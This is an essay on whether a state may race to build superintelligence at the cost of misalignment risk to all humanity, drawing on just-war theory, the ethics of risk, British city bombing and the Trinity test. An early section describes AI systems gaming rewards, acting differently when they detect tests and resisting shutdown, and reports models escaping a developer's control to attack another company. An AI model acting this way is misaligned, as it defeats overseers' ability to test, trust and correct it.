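# May a State Put Everyone at Risk from Misaligned AI for Its Own Security?

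## What it means for a state to put everyone at risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it, but some strategists think the first state to do so could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all the others. That belief gives a state a reason to race, meaning to develop AI faster than it would if safety were its only concern, in order to be ahead of a rival. If AI developed this way escapes human control, people in every country suffer the harm, including people whose governments never had an AI programme.

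Suppose the leaders of state A learn that their rival, state B, is about two years from superintelligence. They expect B to use it to dictate terms to them, so they cut short their safety testing and switch on their own system first. Country C is not racing and has no quarrel with A or B. Its citizens have no vote in A, but they face the same danger as A's citizens. May A put them at risk for its own security? And is that A's decision to make?

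In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) have the United States and China in mind as the two racers, although they doubt that China is racing yet. They quote three other writers on AI strategy, who warn that officials who see the choice as "risk omnicide or lose" might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

### Why an AI might escape control

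Misalignment risk is the chance that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and that nobody can stop it. The risk arises because developers train these systems rather than programming their goals directly. They do this in part through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and the training process rewards results that look like what the developers want.

Training by reward can go wrong in two ways, as Rendall and colleagues explain. First, a reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, rewards shape what a system does but reveal little about why it does it. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system could behave quite differently once deployed. Even without malice, a superintelligence with some other goal might harm people as a by-product of pursuing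 it, for instance by using up resources they need. It would also have an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve its goal while off.

Recent evidence gives this worry some support. In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as an example of AI systems knowingly violating rules in pursuit of reward. They add that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes a passed test weaker evidence than it seems. These systems were not superintelligent, and one break-in is far from the end of human control. Still, developers' rules and tests are less reliable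 safeguards than a state might have hoped.

Estimates of the risk differ so much that it is hard to know how to use them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5%, though people who attend such an event are not a random sample. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists other estimates, including 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

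All of these numbers concern AI as a whole, but State A would need to know how much its own hurry adds to the danger that would exist anyway. Its hurry may add little if B would build the same thing just as carelessly a year later, but a lot if it makes B hurry too.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi. As they reach a canal, the bridge begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because jumping would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

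The driver in Häggström's analogy stands for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release a new model. Häggström points out that nobody has a reliable probability for the AI risk, that the stakes are vastly greater, and that the driver at least asks. He thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint.

A state that races for its security has a better reason than saving five minutes. Suppose a car is chasing the taxi, the driver believes the men in it mean to kidnap the family, and a stranger is sharing the ride. Jumping might now be sensible, depending on how sure the driver is about the men, whether there is a side street, and what the odds really are. The stranger's case is harder. The kidnappers might take him too, just as a victorious B might dictate to C, but C may have no more reason to want A as its master than to want B.

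### How a risk can wrong someone it never harms

If A's gamble comes off, nobody in C has lost a thing. It is tempting to conclude that nobody in C has a complaint.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss a standard example against this view. Your friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The chamber is empty, and you never find out. You suffer no injury or fear, but he has plainly wronged you. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that the case closely resembles an ordinary violation of rights. No amount of fun could justify it, a third party could use force to stop it, and the state could punish it afterwards.

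Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong to put people at risk. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that intentionally exposing people to a risk they have not agreed to can be a harm in itself. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, replies that risk is harmful in few cases or none, so if it matters morally, it must be for another reason. One possible reason, which Maheshwari and Nyholm take from the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, is that the person imposing the risk acts as if he had authority over someone else's life. (Their own account is based on domination, meaning unchecked power over others.) Oberdiek's explanation fits states fairly well, because C would still have a complaint even if A was lucky and no harm occurred.

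A ban on imposing any risk would be absurd. Smith observes that making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills your neighbour. Driving through a town endangers everyone who lives there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) concludes that a strict right against all exposure to risk would make human society impossible. It proposes a provisional right, which good enough reasons can override. The "exemption problem" is its name for the task of working out when they do.

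Smith shows why a cut-off that allows small risks and forbids large ones fails. The reason for taking a risk also matters, and so does the way it falls across people. If someone puts one bullet in one of a hundred thousand revolvers, picks a revolver at random, and fires it at a sleeping man, his chance of dying is about one in 600,000, but firing is still wrong. If someone pours a toxic chemical into a river and exposes a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million risk each, no individual's risk is high, but the chance that somebody gets hurt is over 60%.

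Racing to superintelligence is far riskier for others than making toast. If the survey's mean answer were right, each person's risk would be close to one in six. The race also differs from the river case, where most people would escape harm whatever happened, because a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone at once.

Fair exchange is a better solution to the exemption problem. I may put you at risk by driving past your house because you may do the same to me, and we both gain from living in a place with cars. On the encyclopedia's account, exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system that benefits her. C has no such arrangement with A, because C imposes no comparable risk in return and nobody has promised it a share of the gains. A could try to offer C a share, which would strengthen A's case.

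### Five tests

Most thinking about what a state may do to outsiders for its own safety comes from just-war theory, the part of ethics about when and how a state may fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional conditions for going to war. Just cause, necessity, proportionality and authority also apply to racing. The other two, right intention and a reasonable prospect of success, matter less. *War* suggests that intention may be irrelevant, and a poor prospect of success mainly makes a war harder to justify as proportionate. Consent is not one of the six conditions, so it has to come from the ethics of risk.

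A state has just cause only if it is responding to a wrong grave enough to warrant what it does. Traditionally, only defending itself or an ally and rescuing people from atrocities qualify. A could have just cause to resist domination by B, but not to gain market share or prestige.

Necessity requires that no less harmful course would achieve the same protection. If you can stop an attacker by knocking him out, you may not kill him. A must therefore compare the race with alternatives such as a treaty, joint safety research or a slower programme with better security. The comparison is harder when an alternative is safer but less likely to work, because A must then judge whether the drop in expected harm is large enough to require accepting the lower odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* adds that if the only alternative to fighting is submission, necessity turns into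 a question of proportionality. Leaders who present the choice as "race or be ruled" therefore skip the necessity test by assuming there are no other options, and they need to defend that assumption.

Proportionality requires that the harm or risk an act imposes, including on outsiders, not exceed the good it secures. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, the comparison uses expected harm, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. Many just-war theorists let a state give its own citizens some extra weight. That helps A less than it would in an ordinary war, because a misaligned AI would kill A's citizens too. There is also no agreed limit on acceptable risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks that AI companies have published typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power.

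The people exposed to a risk have consented to it if they have agreed, in person or through someone entitled to speak for them. Consent cannot require each individual's agreement, since that would give every person on Earth a veto over any large project. Häggström accepts this and calls for "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead.

Authority is the standing to make a decision for the people it puts at risk, and it is separate from their consent. A ship's captain may steer through a storm over the passengers' objections, because deciding the course is the captain's job. According to the encyclopedia, a government's authority in war comes from its own political community. A vote in A's parliament could authorise A's leaders to gamble with the lives of A's citizens, but it is hard to see how it could authorise them to gamble with the lives of C's citizens.

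### Endangering people without attacking them

These tests need some adjusting, because just-war theory was developed to judge violence against an enemy. Under its rules of conduct, an army may target soldiers but may harm civilians only as a side effect, and only if the harm is necessary and proportionate. A state that races targets nobody, so the risk it imposes most closely resembles this side effect, with all of humanity in the position of the civilians. Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just-war theorist, held that a person becomes open to attack only through some act of his own that gives up his rights, and the people of C have done nothing like that.

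A never meant to endanger C, but that does little to justify the risk. Smith imagines someone offering a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he plays the hundred-thousand-revolver version of roulette on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast and has no wish to put his neighbour at risk, yet he is hardly better than someone who enjoys the danger. Security is a far more important aim than toast, and its importance would have to justify the risk A imposes.

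A would also be acting before B has attacked anyone, which makes racing resemble preventive war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a preventive war could in principle be a last resort, but warns that people almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its side effects. A frightened government could easily misjudge an AI race in the same way. But A has a reply that most states starting preventive wars lack. A country can often still defend itself after an invasion begins, but if B gained a decisive advantage, A might have no later chance to resist.

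### Being right and being entitled to decide

Whether it is right to take the risk is a separate question from whether this state is entitled to take it on everyone's behalf. The second question is about legitimacy, and the two can have different answers.

In one version of the taxi case, the kidnappers are real, there is no side street, and capture would almost certainly mean death. The driver has time to ask his passengers but doesn't. He jumps and lands safely. He made the right choice, but the stranger in the back can still object that his life was at stake and nobody consulted him. In another version, there are no kidnappers, and everyone in the car, sober and fully informed, tells the driver to jump to save five minutes. Jumping is still stupid, even with their permission.

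Likewise, state A might run a risk that was worth running without having any right to run it on C's behalf, and a world assembly might approve a reckless project. A lack of legitimacy doesn't always rule out acting. The encyclopedia treats fighting without authorisation as an additional wrong, which a strong enough case for war could outweigh, and a driver with half a second to react has no time to consult the people at risk. Governments have had years to think about superintelligence, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for them.

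The passengers also had an agreed figure for the danger, 1%, and C does not. If A's leaders put the danger at 1% and C's government puts it at 20%, neither can look up the answer. If A decides alone, it acts on its own estimate, which it made while afraid of B.

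## British bombing of German cities and the plea of supreme emergency, 1940–1942

When France surrendered in June 1940, Britain lost any early prospect of fighting Germany on land. Its bombers were almost the only way it could still attack Germany itself. Over the next two years the government moved from bombing factories and docks to bombing cities, deliberately killing people who had no part in the fighting. Michael Walzer's defence of the early part of this campaign is the most famous argument that a state may sacrifice innocent people abroad to save itself. The early bombing is probably the strongest wartime precedent a state could cite to excuse putting the world at risk for its own security.

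### From factories to cities

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, traces the change in British bombing policy through the orders to Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that carried out the raids. The order of June 1940 required crews to identify and aim at particular targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, crews had new instructions simply to aim at the centre of a city. A directive of 14 February 1942 made German civilian morale the main objective and required crews to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted working-class housing to be the prime target and thought the RAF could make a third of all Germans homeless by 1943.

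Part of the reason was technical. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about a third of the planes never attacked their target and only a third of the rest dropped their bombs within five miles of it. An officer who ordered a raid on a factory could expect to hit the town instead.

Walzer estimates that the bombing of cities killed some 300,000 Germans over the whole war, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Most of the deaths came after 1942. The raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed up to 41,000 people. Walzer gives about 100,000 for Dresden in 1945, but a commission of historians later put the number at no more than 25,000.

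The policy had a doubtful mandate even at home. Churchill claimed that Londoners would vote against any agreement to stop the bombing of cities. No such vote was held, and in a 1941 poll only 45% of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in rural northern areas that German bombs had barely touched. In 1944, most British people still believed that the RAF was attacking only military targets.

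### Walzer's argument

Walzer holds that no military advantage can justify attacking civilians in an ordinary war. He makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

Walzer needs both conditions because every losing side thinks it is desperate. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that we often expect people to accept death rather than kill someone innocent. Defeat can also mean paying an indemnity or losing a province, and neither would justify a massacre. A Nazi victory, however, would have meant the murder and enslavement of whole peoples, and Walzer calls the consequences "immeasurably awful".

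He then imagines himself in the seat of power, in what he admits is a fantasy. Suppose that unless the RAF bombs cities, the chance of ever defeating Germany falls drastically. He must choose whether to wager a "determinate crime", the killing of a limited number of innocent people, against an evil without limit. Walzer puts no figures on the odds. He says only that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the easier the bombing was to justify. A leader may make the wager only after studying the case closely, taking the best advice and looking for another way, and his fear must not be hysterical or self-serving. If all that is true, Walzer thinks he must bomb. (Later in the book he extends the plea to nuclear threats.)

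Walzer holds that the victims keep their rights when a leader overrides them, and that the leader is guilty of a crime even if he had to commit it. He therefore sees some point in the government's refusal to give a peerage to Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from 1942. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to tell the country openly about the wrongs done for its survival.

Walzer thinks the plea of supreme emergency held from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. In July 1942 Churchill said that Russian victories over the German army and American help had opened other ways of winning. From then on, defenders of the bombing argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer doesn't think this is enough, because the plea can justify bombing only to prevent a disastrous defeat, not to win sooner or with fewer deaths.

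He makes a related point about Hiroshima. American leaders said that the atomic bomb prevented a far greater slaughter, but they would have caused much of that slaughter themselves by pursuing Japan's unconditional surrender when they could have settled for less. A state in an AI race should likewise ask whether it has helped create its own emergency. If B is hurrying mainly because A is, then A is partly responsible for the danger it faces.

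### How near must a threat be?

Germany was already at war with Britain in 1940. But State A fears something that B has not yet done, so A also has to show that a state may act that early.

The strictest test of when self-defence justifies an attack comes from the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer used to supply rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed it in December 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that only a need for self-defence could justify such an act, and that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Walzer thinks this allows little more than a reflex, like throwing up your arms before a blow lands. States can often see a war coming days or weeks ahead.

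Preventive war, an attack meant to head off a distant danger, is at the other extreme. Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a modern example. For centuries European statesmen justified such wars by the balance of power, the idea that no state should grow strong enough to dominate the rest. They argued that the balance protected everyone's liberty, and that a state would lose less by fighting a rising rival early than by waiting until the rival was stronger. The case for racing to superintelligence is very similar.

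Walzer rejects wars fought only because a neighbour is growing stronger. Power is always shifting, so a rule that allowed war at every shift would produce endless wars. His deeper objection is that the neighbour does you no wrong by growing stronger, so if you attack it for that, you kill soldiers who were doing nothing to you.

Walzer's example is the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the grandson of Louis XIV of France received the Spanish throne, and Louis refused to promise that the two crowns would stay separate. An alliance led by Britain went to war to stop him from dominating Europe. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel based his rules for when preventive war is legitimate on this case, but conceded that the allies had turned out to be too suspicious. Walzer thinks Britain should have drawn closer to Austria and waited to see what Louis did.

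Walzer draws the line between Webster's reflex and preventive war, at what he calls "sufficient threat". A state may strike first if its enemy has shown a clear intention to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. The build-up of an ordinary arms race does not count as such a threat unless it breaks an agreed limit. He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had announced that if there was a war, his goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the fighting, but that Israel could not be expected to live under such a threat.

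B's AI programme would probably not meet this test, because building a powerful technology does not show an intention to injure anyone. A could reply that it might have no later chance to resist. This is a real difficulty for Walzer, whose test works best when a danger becomes clear while there is still time to act. But Britain had already seen Germany overrun France, whereas A would be relying on a forecast that B will succeed, that it will use its success to dominate others, and that nobody could stop it afterwards.

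A could add that it is only building something, which nobody would call a war. Walzer does allow some preventive force short of war, such as the embargo and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq in the 1990s. In a preface added in 2006, he explains that such measures lack war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. But the consequences of racing to superintelligence are also unpredictable and could be catastrophic. In the same preface, Walzer says that the case for invading Iraq in 2003 depended on optimism about how much harm the war would do. He argues that leaders had no moral right to that optimism, "given the nature of the risks that we are imposing on other people".

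### Is it ever permissible to kill the innocent?

Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that a state may never target civilians. He thinks civilians have no real right to protection if they lose it whenever a foreign government is desperate enough.

Bellamy also denies that Britain faced the choice Walzer imagines. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the RAF, had favoured attacks on the enemy's population since the end of the First World War. By 1940 the air force offered ministers few alternatives to bombing cities because it had spent two decades preparing to do so. John Slessor, another RAF officer, had proposed using aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines instead. The bombing of cities did not save Britain in 1940 either. Bellamy credits Germany's failure to win control of the skies over Britain, and he notes that German production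 more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944. His account is a serious problem for anyone who uses the case as a precedent, because leaders who say they must race or submit may have closed off the other options themselves when they decided what to fund years earlier.

Walzer concedes that the real choice was less stark than his imagined one. On the principle, he replies that a leader may sacrifice himself to uphold the moral law but may not sacrifice his country, because a leader's job is to secure its survival. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, discusses a compromise by the philosopher Brian Orend, who says that the bombing was wrong but excusable. Orend compares it to a terrified man grabbing a bystander as a shield. Primoratz answers that governments discuss such decisions in committees rather than making them in terror, and British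 records show that the government did so in this case.

Even Bellamy's ban would not settle the matter for A, because it covers only deliberate killing. In a supreme emergency, he would let pilots fly higher for their own safety and drop more bombs on a military target, though many more civilians would die as a side effect. A does not aim to kill anyone in C, so on his view its race would have to be proportionate. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) is stricter about war in general, arguing that if Walzer is right about supreme emergencies, a state can justifiably wage war only in such an emergency. A state that applied so strict a standard to the unintended deaths of war could hardly dismiss the unintended risks of a race.

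### Why should one nation's survival count for more?

It is odd that a nation may kill bystanders to save itself when an individual may not. Walzer admits he is not sure he can explain the difference. He considers whether it is a matter of numbers, but then a large nation would have more right to save itself than a small one, which he doubts. He settles on the value of political communities, whose members share a way of life and pass it on to their children. He says that we can live in a world with some murders in it, but that a world in which whole peoples are massacred is unbearable.

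Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, reports an objection by the philosopher Daniel Statman. The plea of supreme emergency seems to permit a small, decent country to kill an even larger number of innocent people in an aggressive neighbouring country if that is the only way to prevent its own extermination. The plea therefore can't rest simply on choosing the smaller number of deaths. Statman thinks self-defence can't justify it either, because a German child was not responsible for the threat. Benbaji tries to defend Walzer by arguing that some killings are worse than others. Murderers who act on the belief that their victims have no moral worth commit a greater evil than ordinary murderers, so preventing their crimes might justify more deaths. This argument applies to a country that faces extermination by people like the Nazis, but not to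 one that merely faces a powerful rival.

Primoratz would narrow the plea to cases in which an enemy is about to exterminate a people or drive it from its land. For him, neither the loss of political independence nor enslavement is enough, since people who survive can still hope to be free. By that standard, the threat that B would dictate terms to A would not justify the plea. A might answer that superintelligence could make B's rule permanent, which would be worse than most conquests in history. But A's citizens would probably still be alive under B's rule, and they might not be if A's own AI escaped control.

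In a later essay that Primoratz quotes, Walzer says that the end of a community's life is the greatest loss we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". Britain wagered a limited crime against an unlimited evil, but A would be risking the one loss that Walzer ranks above the loss it hopes to avoid. A could still argue that humanity's destruction was very unlikely and the end of its own community nearly certain, but it would need reliable odds, which Walzer's argument does not supply.

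### Every leader sees an emergency

Primoratz also reports the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's warning that many Americans would have called the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001 a supreme emergency. That period fell far short of Walzer's standard. Bellamy adds that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have made the same plea for their campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo, though he doesn't find it plausible. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a country's enemies could invoke the idea too. In an AI race they surely would, because A and B have equal reason to fear each other's programmes.

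Walzer sees this danger. He calls "emergency" and "crisis" cant words that prepare people for brutality, and he wants the public to distrust them in wartime. But he thinks that refusing to look at such cases would make it harder to say where necessity ends. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the plea as tightly limited, and Primoratz observes that people can misapply any moral rule. These replies are stronger for a historian, who can check whether a danger was really both close and terrible, than for a cabinet. Ministers have to judge the danger while they are frightened, often with secret information that nobody outside the room can challenge.

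### The Norwegian case

Churchill first pleaded supreme emergency to justify acting against a neutral country. In the first winter of the war, German ships were carrying Swedish iron ore down the coast through Norwegian waters. Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, wanted to mine those waters. He told the cabinet that small nations must not tie Britain's hands while it was fighting for their freedom. He expected Germany to respond by attacking Norway, and thought Britain would gain more than it lost from such an attack. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded the next day. Germany occupied Norway for the rest of the war and continued to receive the ore.

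Walzer thinks Churchill was wrong. The armies in the west had not yet fought a battle, and Britain was hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to escape defeat. Britain's just cause against Germany did not give it the right to put Norwegian lives at risk. The Norwegians may not have seen the danger Nazism posed to them, but the decision to join the struggle was theirs. Walzer leaves open the possibility that a state might have to override even a neutral country's rights in a true emergency.

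The people who died in Hamburg and Lübeck lived in the state that posed the threat. Walzer insists that this did not reduce their rights, and that a German civilian had the same claim to safety as a French one. He also admits that everyone would find the wager harder to defend if it had meant slaughtering the French. Living in Germany did, however, connect the victims to the raids' purpose of weakening Germany's war effort. Endangering the people of C does nothing to weaken B. The people of C are closer to the Libyans in an example that Benbaji discusses, in which the United States may not divert an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers.

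Norway at least lay on the supply route for the ore Germany needed. Most countries that a misaligned superintelligence would endanger have no such connection to the contest between A and B.

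## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942–1945

In 1942, physicists working for the United States government asked whether the atomic bomb they were designing might set fire to the air and kill everyone on Earth, including people in neutral countries. The physicists believed they were racing Germany to build the bomb. Their calculations satisfied them that the air would not burn, and on 16 July 1945 they exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity.

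### Teller's question

Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere while he was at Berkeley, where about eight physicists were working out the theory of the bomb. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei (the cores of atoms). The group also hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This would start fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy, but only at enormous heat. Teller pointed out that the bomb would heat the surrounding air too. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse. If each fusion set off others, the reaction might spread around the world.

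Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was there and later led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Bethe remembered that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, called ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe stayed behind to check the physics and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

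Oppenheimer visited Compton, who was on holiday at a lakeside house in Michigan. The science writer Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, dates the visit to July 1943, a year later than Bethe did. Ball says the two men feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they decided to continue and work out the danger as they went. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. According to Bethe, Konopinski's calculations settled it before the test.

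People at the Trinity test were still thinking about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi offered bets on it, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, a senior project official, saw the flash last much longer than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in a report dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Häggström describes it as a study that the project had before Trinity. The date rules that out, though the wartime calculations were probably similar.

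For a nuclear fire to spread through the air, each newly heated region must produce energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at tremendous speed, which requires a tremendous temperature. When they do fuse, they throw out fast particles that heat the air nearby. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them. Fast electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei, and most of it flies straight out of the hot region because air is transparent to it. The three physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. In a very large fireball, the radiation would hit more electrons on its way out, but it would then carry off some of their energy as well. (This is a version of an effect that Compton himself had discovered.)

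Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three chose assumptions that overstated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that met would react and release as much energy as an especially dangerous type of reaction. Even then, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it. It worried them that the margin narrowed at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. But to sustain a reaction at such temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. That would take more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material, even if all its energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*).

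The report ends less confidently than it begins. It leaves open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and there were too few experiments.

### What odds did Compton accept?

Compton's account reached a wide public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". She also wrote that he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had been above a certain figure, and that the calculated odds were slightly below it.

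Horgan and many others give the figure as one in three million. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's own text as "approximately three in one million", which is nine times as high. The popular figure looks like a mistake that writers have copied from one another.

Bethe rejected both. He said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was never a matter of probabilities because it was "simply impossible". Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The overlap makes her a poor source for the conversation, but it also suggests that at least some of the sentiments were Compton's own. The evidence for the threshold is weaker. Buck had no scientific training and was writing fourteen years after the test, and the 1946 report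 compares energy gains with losses and gives no odds.

Bethe is the better witness on the physics, but his certainty in 1991 does not show that everyone was certain in 1945. He told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's, and that the idea went on "spooking in his mind". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so this contrast helped his case. Much later, Teller said in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, that post-war work had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions".

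The bomb could never have ignited the air, and the theorists who had done the calculations were almost sure of that. Compton probably thought there was a small chance it would. In judging his decision, his belief matters more than what later turned out to be true.

### What 770 deaths leaves out

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If the odds of killing them all were one in three million, the expected number of deaths was about 770. With Buck's figure of three in a million, it was about 6,900. Either number could look acceptable in a war that was killing far more people, but neither was a possible death toll from ignition, because ignition would have killed everyone.

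The sum also leaves out everyone who would never have been born. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that about 10 million billion people could yet live on this planet. One three-millionth of that is more than 3 billion. Häggström doesn't base his argument on such numbers, since philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and he thinks the people alive now are reason enough for caution. Still, 770 is too low if the end of humanity is any worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

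A further omission is the chance that the calculation was wrong. Odds of three in a million are the odds if the physicists' argument was sound. The full risk is

P(ignition) = P(ignition if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(ignition if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there was one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw in the argument and, given a flaw, a 1% chance that the air would ignite. These numbers are invented, but neither is outlandish. The possibility of error would add ten in a million to the original risk of three in a million, raising the expected deaths from 6,900 to about 30,000. Past a certain point, refining the calculation hardly helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the whole argument is mistaken. Having someone else look for flaws in the argument is more useful.

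Los Alamos made mistakes. Carr writes that it had to abandon an early plutonium bomb in 1944 because experiments showed the bomb would go off before it was fully assembled. In a rehearsal in May 1945, scientists blew up a pile of TNT laced with radioactive material, and the safety chief estimated that 98% of the material went into the sky, far more than they had predicted. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the group thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, but later found it very difficult. That error happened to be on the safe side. Calculating the energy balance in air was simpler than designing a bomb, so a flaw was presumably less likely, but still possible.

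### The German threat was gone by July 1945

In 1942 the United States had about as strong a just cause as a state could have for developing a dangerous weapon. A Nazi government with the only atomic bomb would have been a supreme emergency even by a narrow definition. But Compton set a stricter standard of proportionality when he told Buck that even Nazi rule was preferable to a chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, his remark rules out any chance at all, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of three in a million. He may have meant any chance too large to dismiss.

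By the time of the test, Germany had been out of the war for more than two months. It had also been a weaker competitor than the Americans feared. According to Ball, the Germans never pursued a bomb with conviction, because their scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. Hitler had also heard about the danger of an endless chain reaction. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg to rule it out, but Heisenberg gave no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not delighted by the thought that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, though this was not why the project stalled.

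The continuing war with Japan gave the Americans another reason to finish the bomb. Carr says that diplomacy also influenced the date of the test, because Harry Truman was about to negotiate with Joseph Stalin at Potsdam and the government wanted him to know whether he had a working weapon. Improving Truman's negotiating position was a much weaker reason to accept a risk to all of humanity than stopping Hitler was.

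Los Alamos needed the test for its plutonium bomb, which was quicker to produce than its uranium bomb, Little Boy, but too complicated to use untested. Its scientists trusted Little Boy without a full-scale trial, but uranium was too scarce to make many of them. Skipping Trinity would not have removed the ignition question, because Little Boy would have raised it over Hiroshima. The real alternative was to delay all nuclear explosions until more people had checked the calculations. That might have prolonged the Pacific war, a serious harm to risk over a danger that turned out not to exist.

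None of this proves the test was wrong. If Bethe was right to be certain, there was no ignition risk to justify. But anyone who accepted a small risk to beat Hitler should have reconsidered it in May 1945. State A could be in the same position if B's programme turned out to be slow or half-hearted after A had spent years and a fortune on its own.

### Who knew?

In Bethe's account, the question went from Teller to Oppenheimer to Compton, and a handful of theorists answered it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans and later criticized them, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders. Compton could judge the physics, but running a laboratory gave him no authority to accept a risk on behalf of the world.

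Hardly anyone else could have objected. Carr describes 200 construction workers who built much of the test site without learning what it was for. The army scheduled the explosion for four in the morning so that few people would see it, and prepared a false announcement about an exploding ammunition dump. A second version gave gas shells as the reason in case fallout forced people from their homes. These precautions concerned people in New Mexico, and nobody planned to tell people in neutral countries such as Sweden, who would also have died if the atmosphere had ignited.

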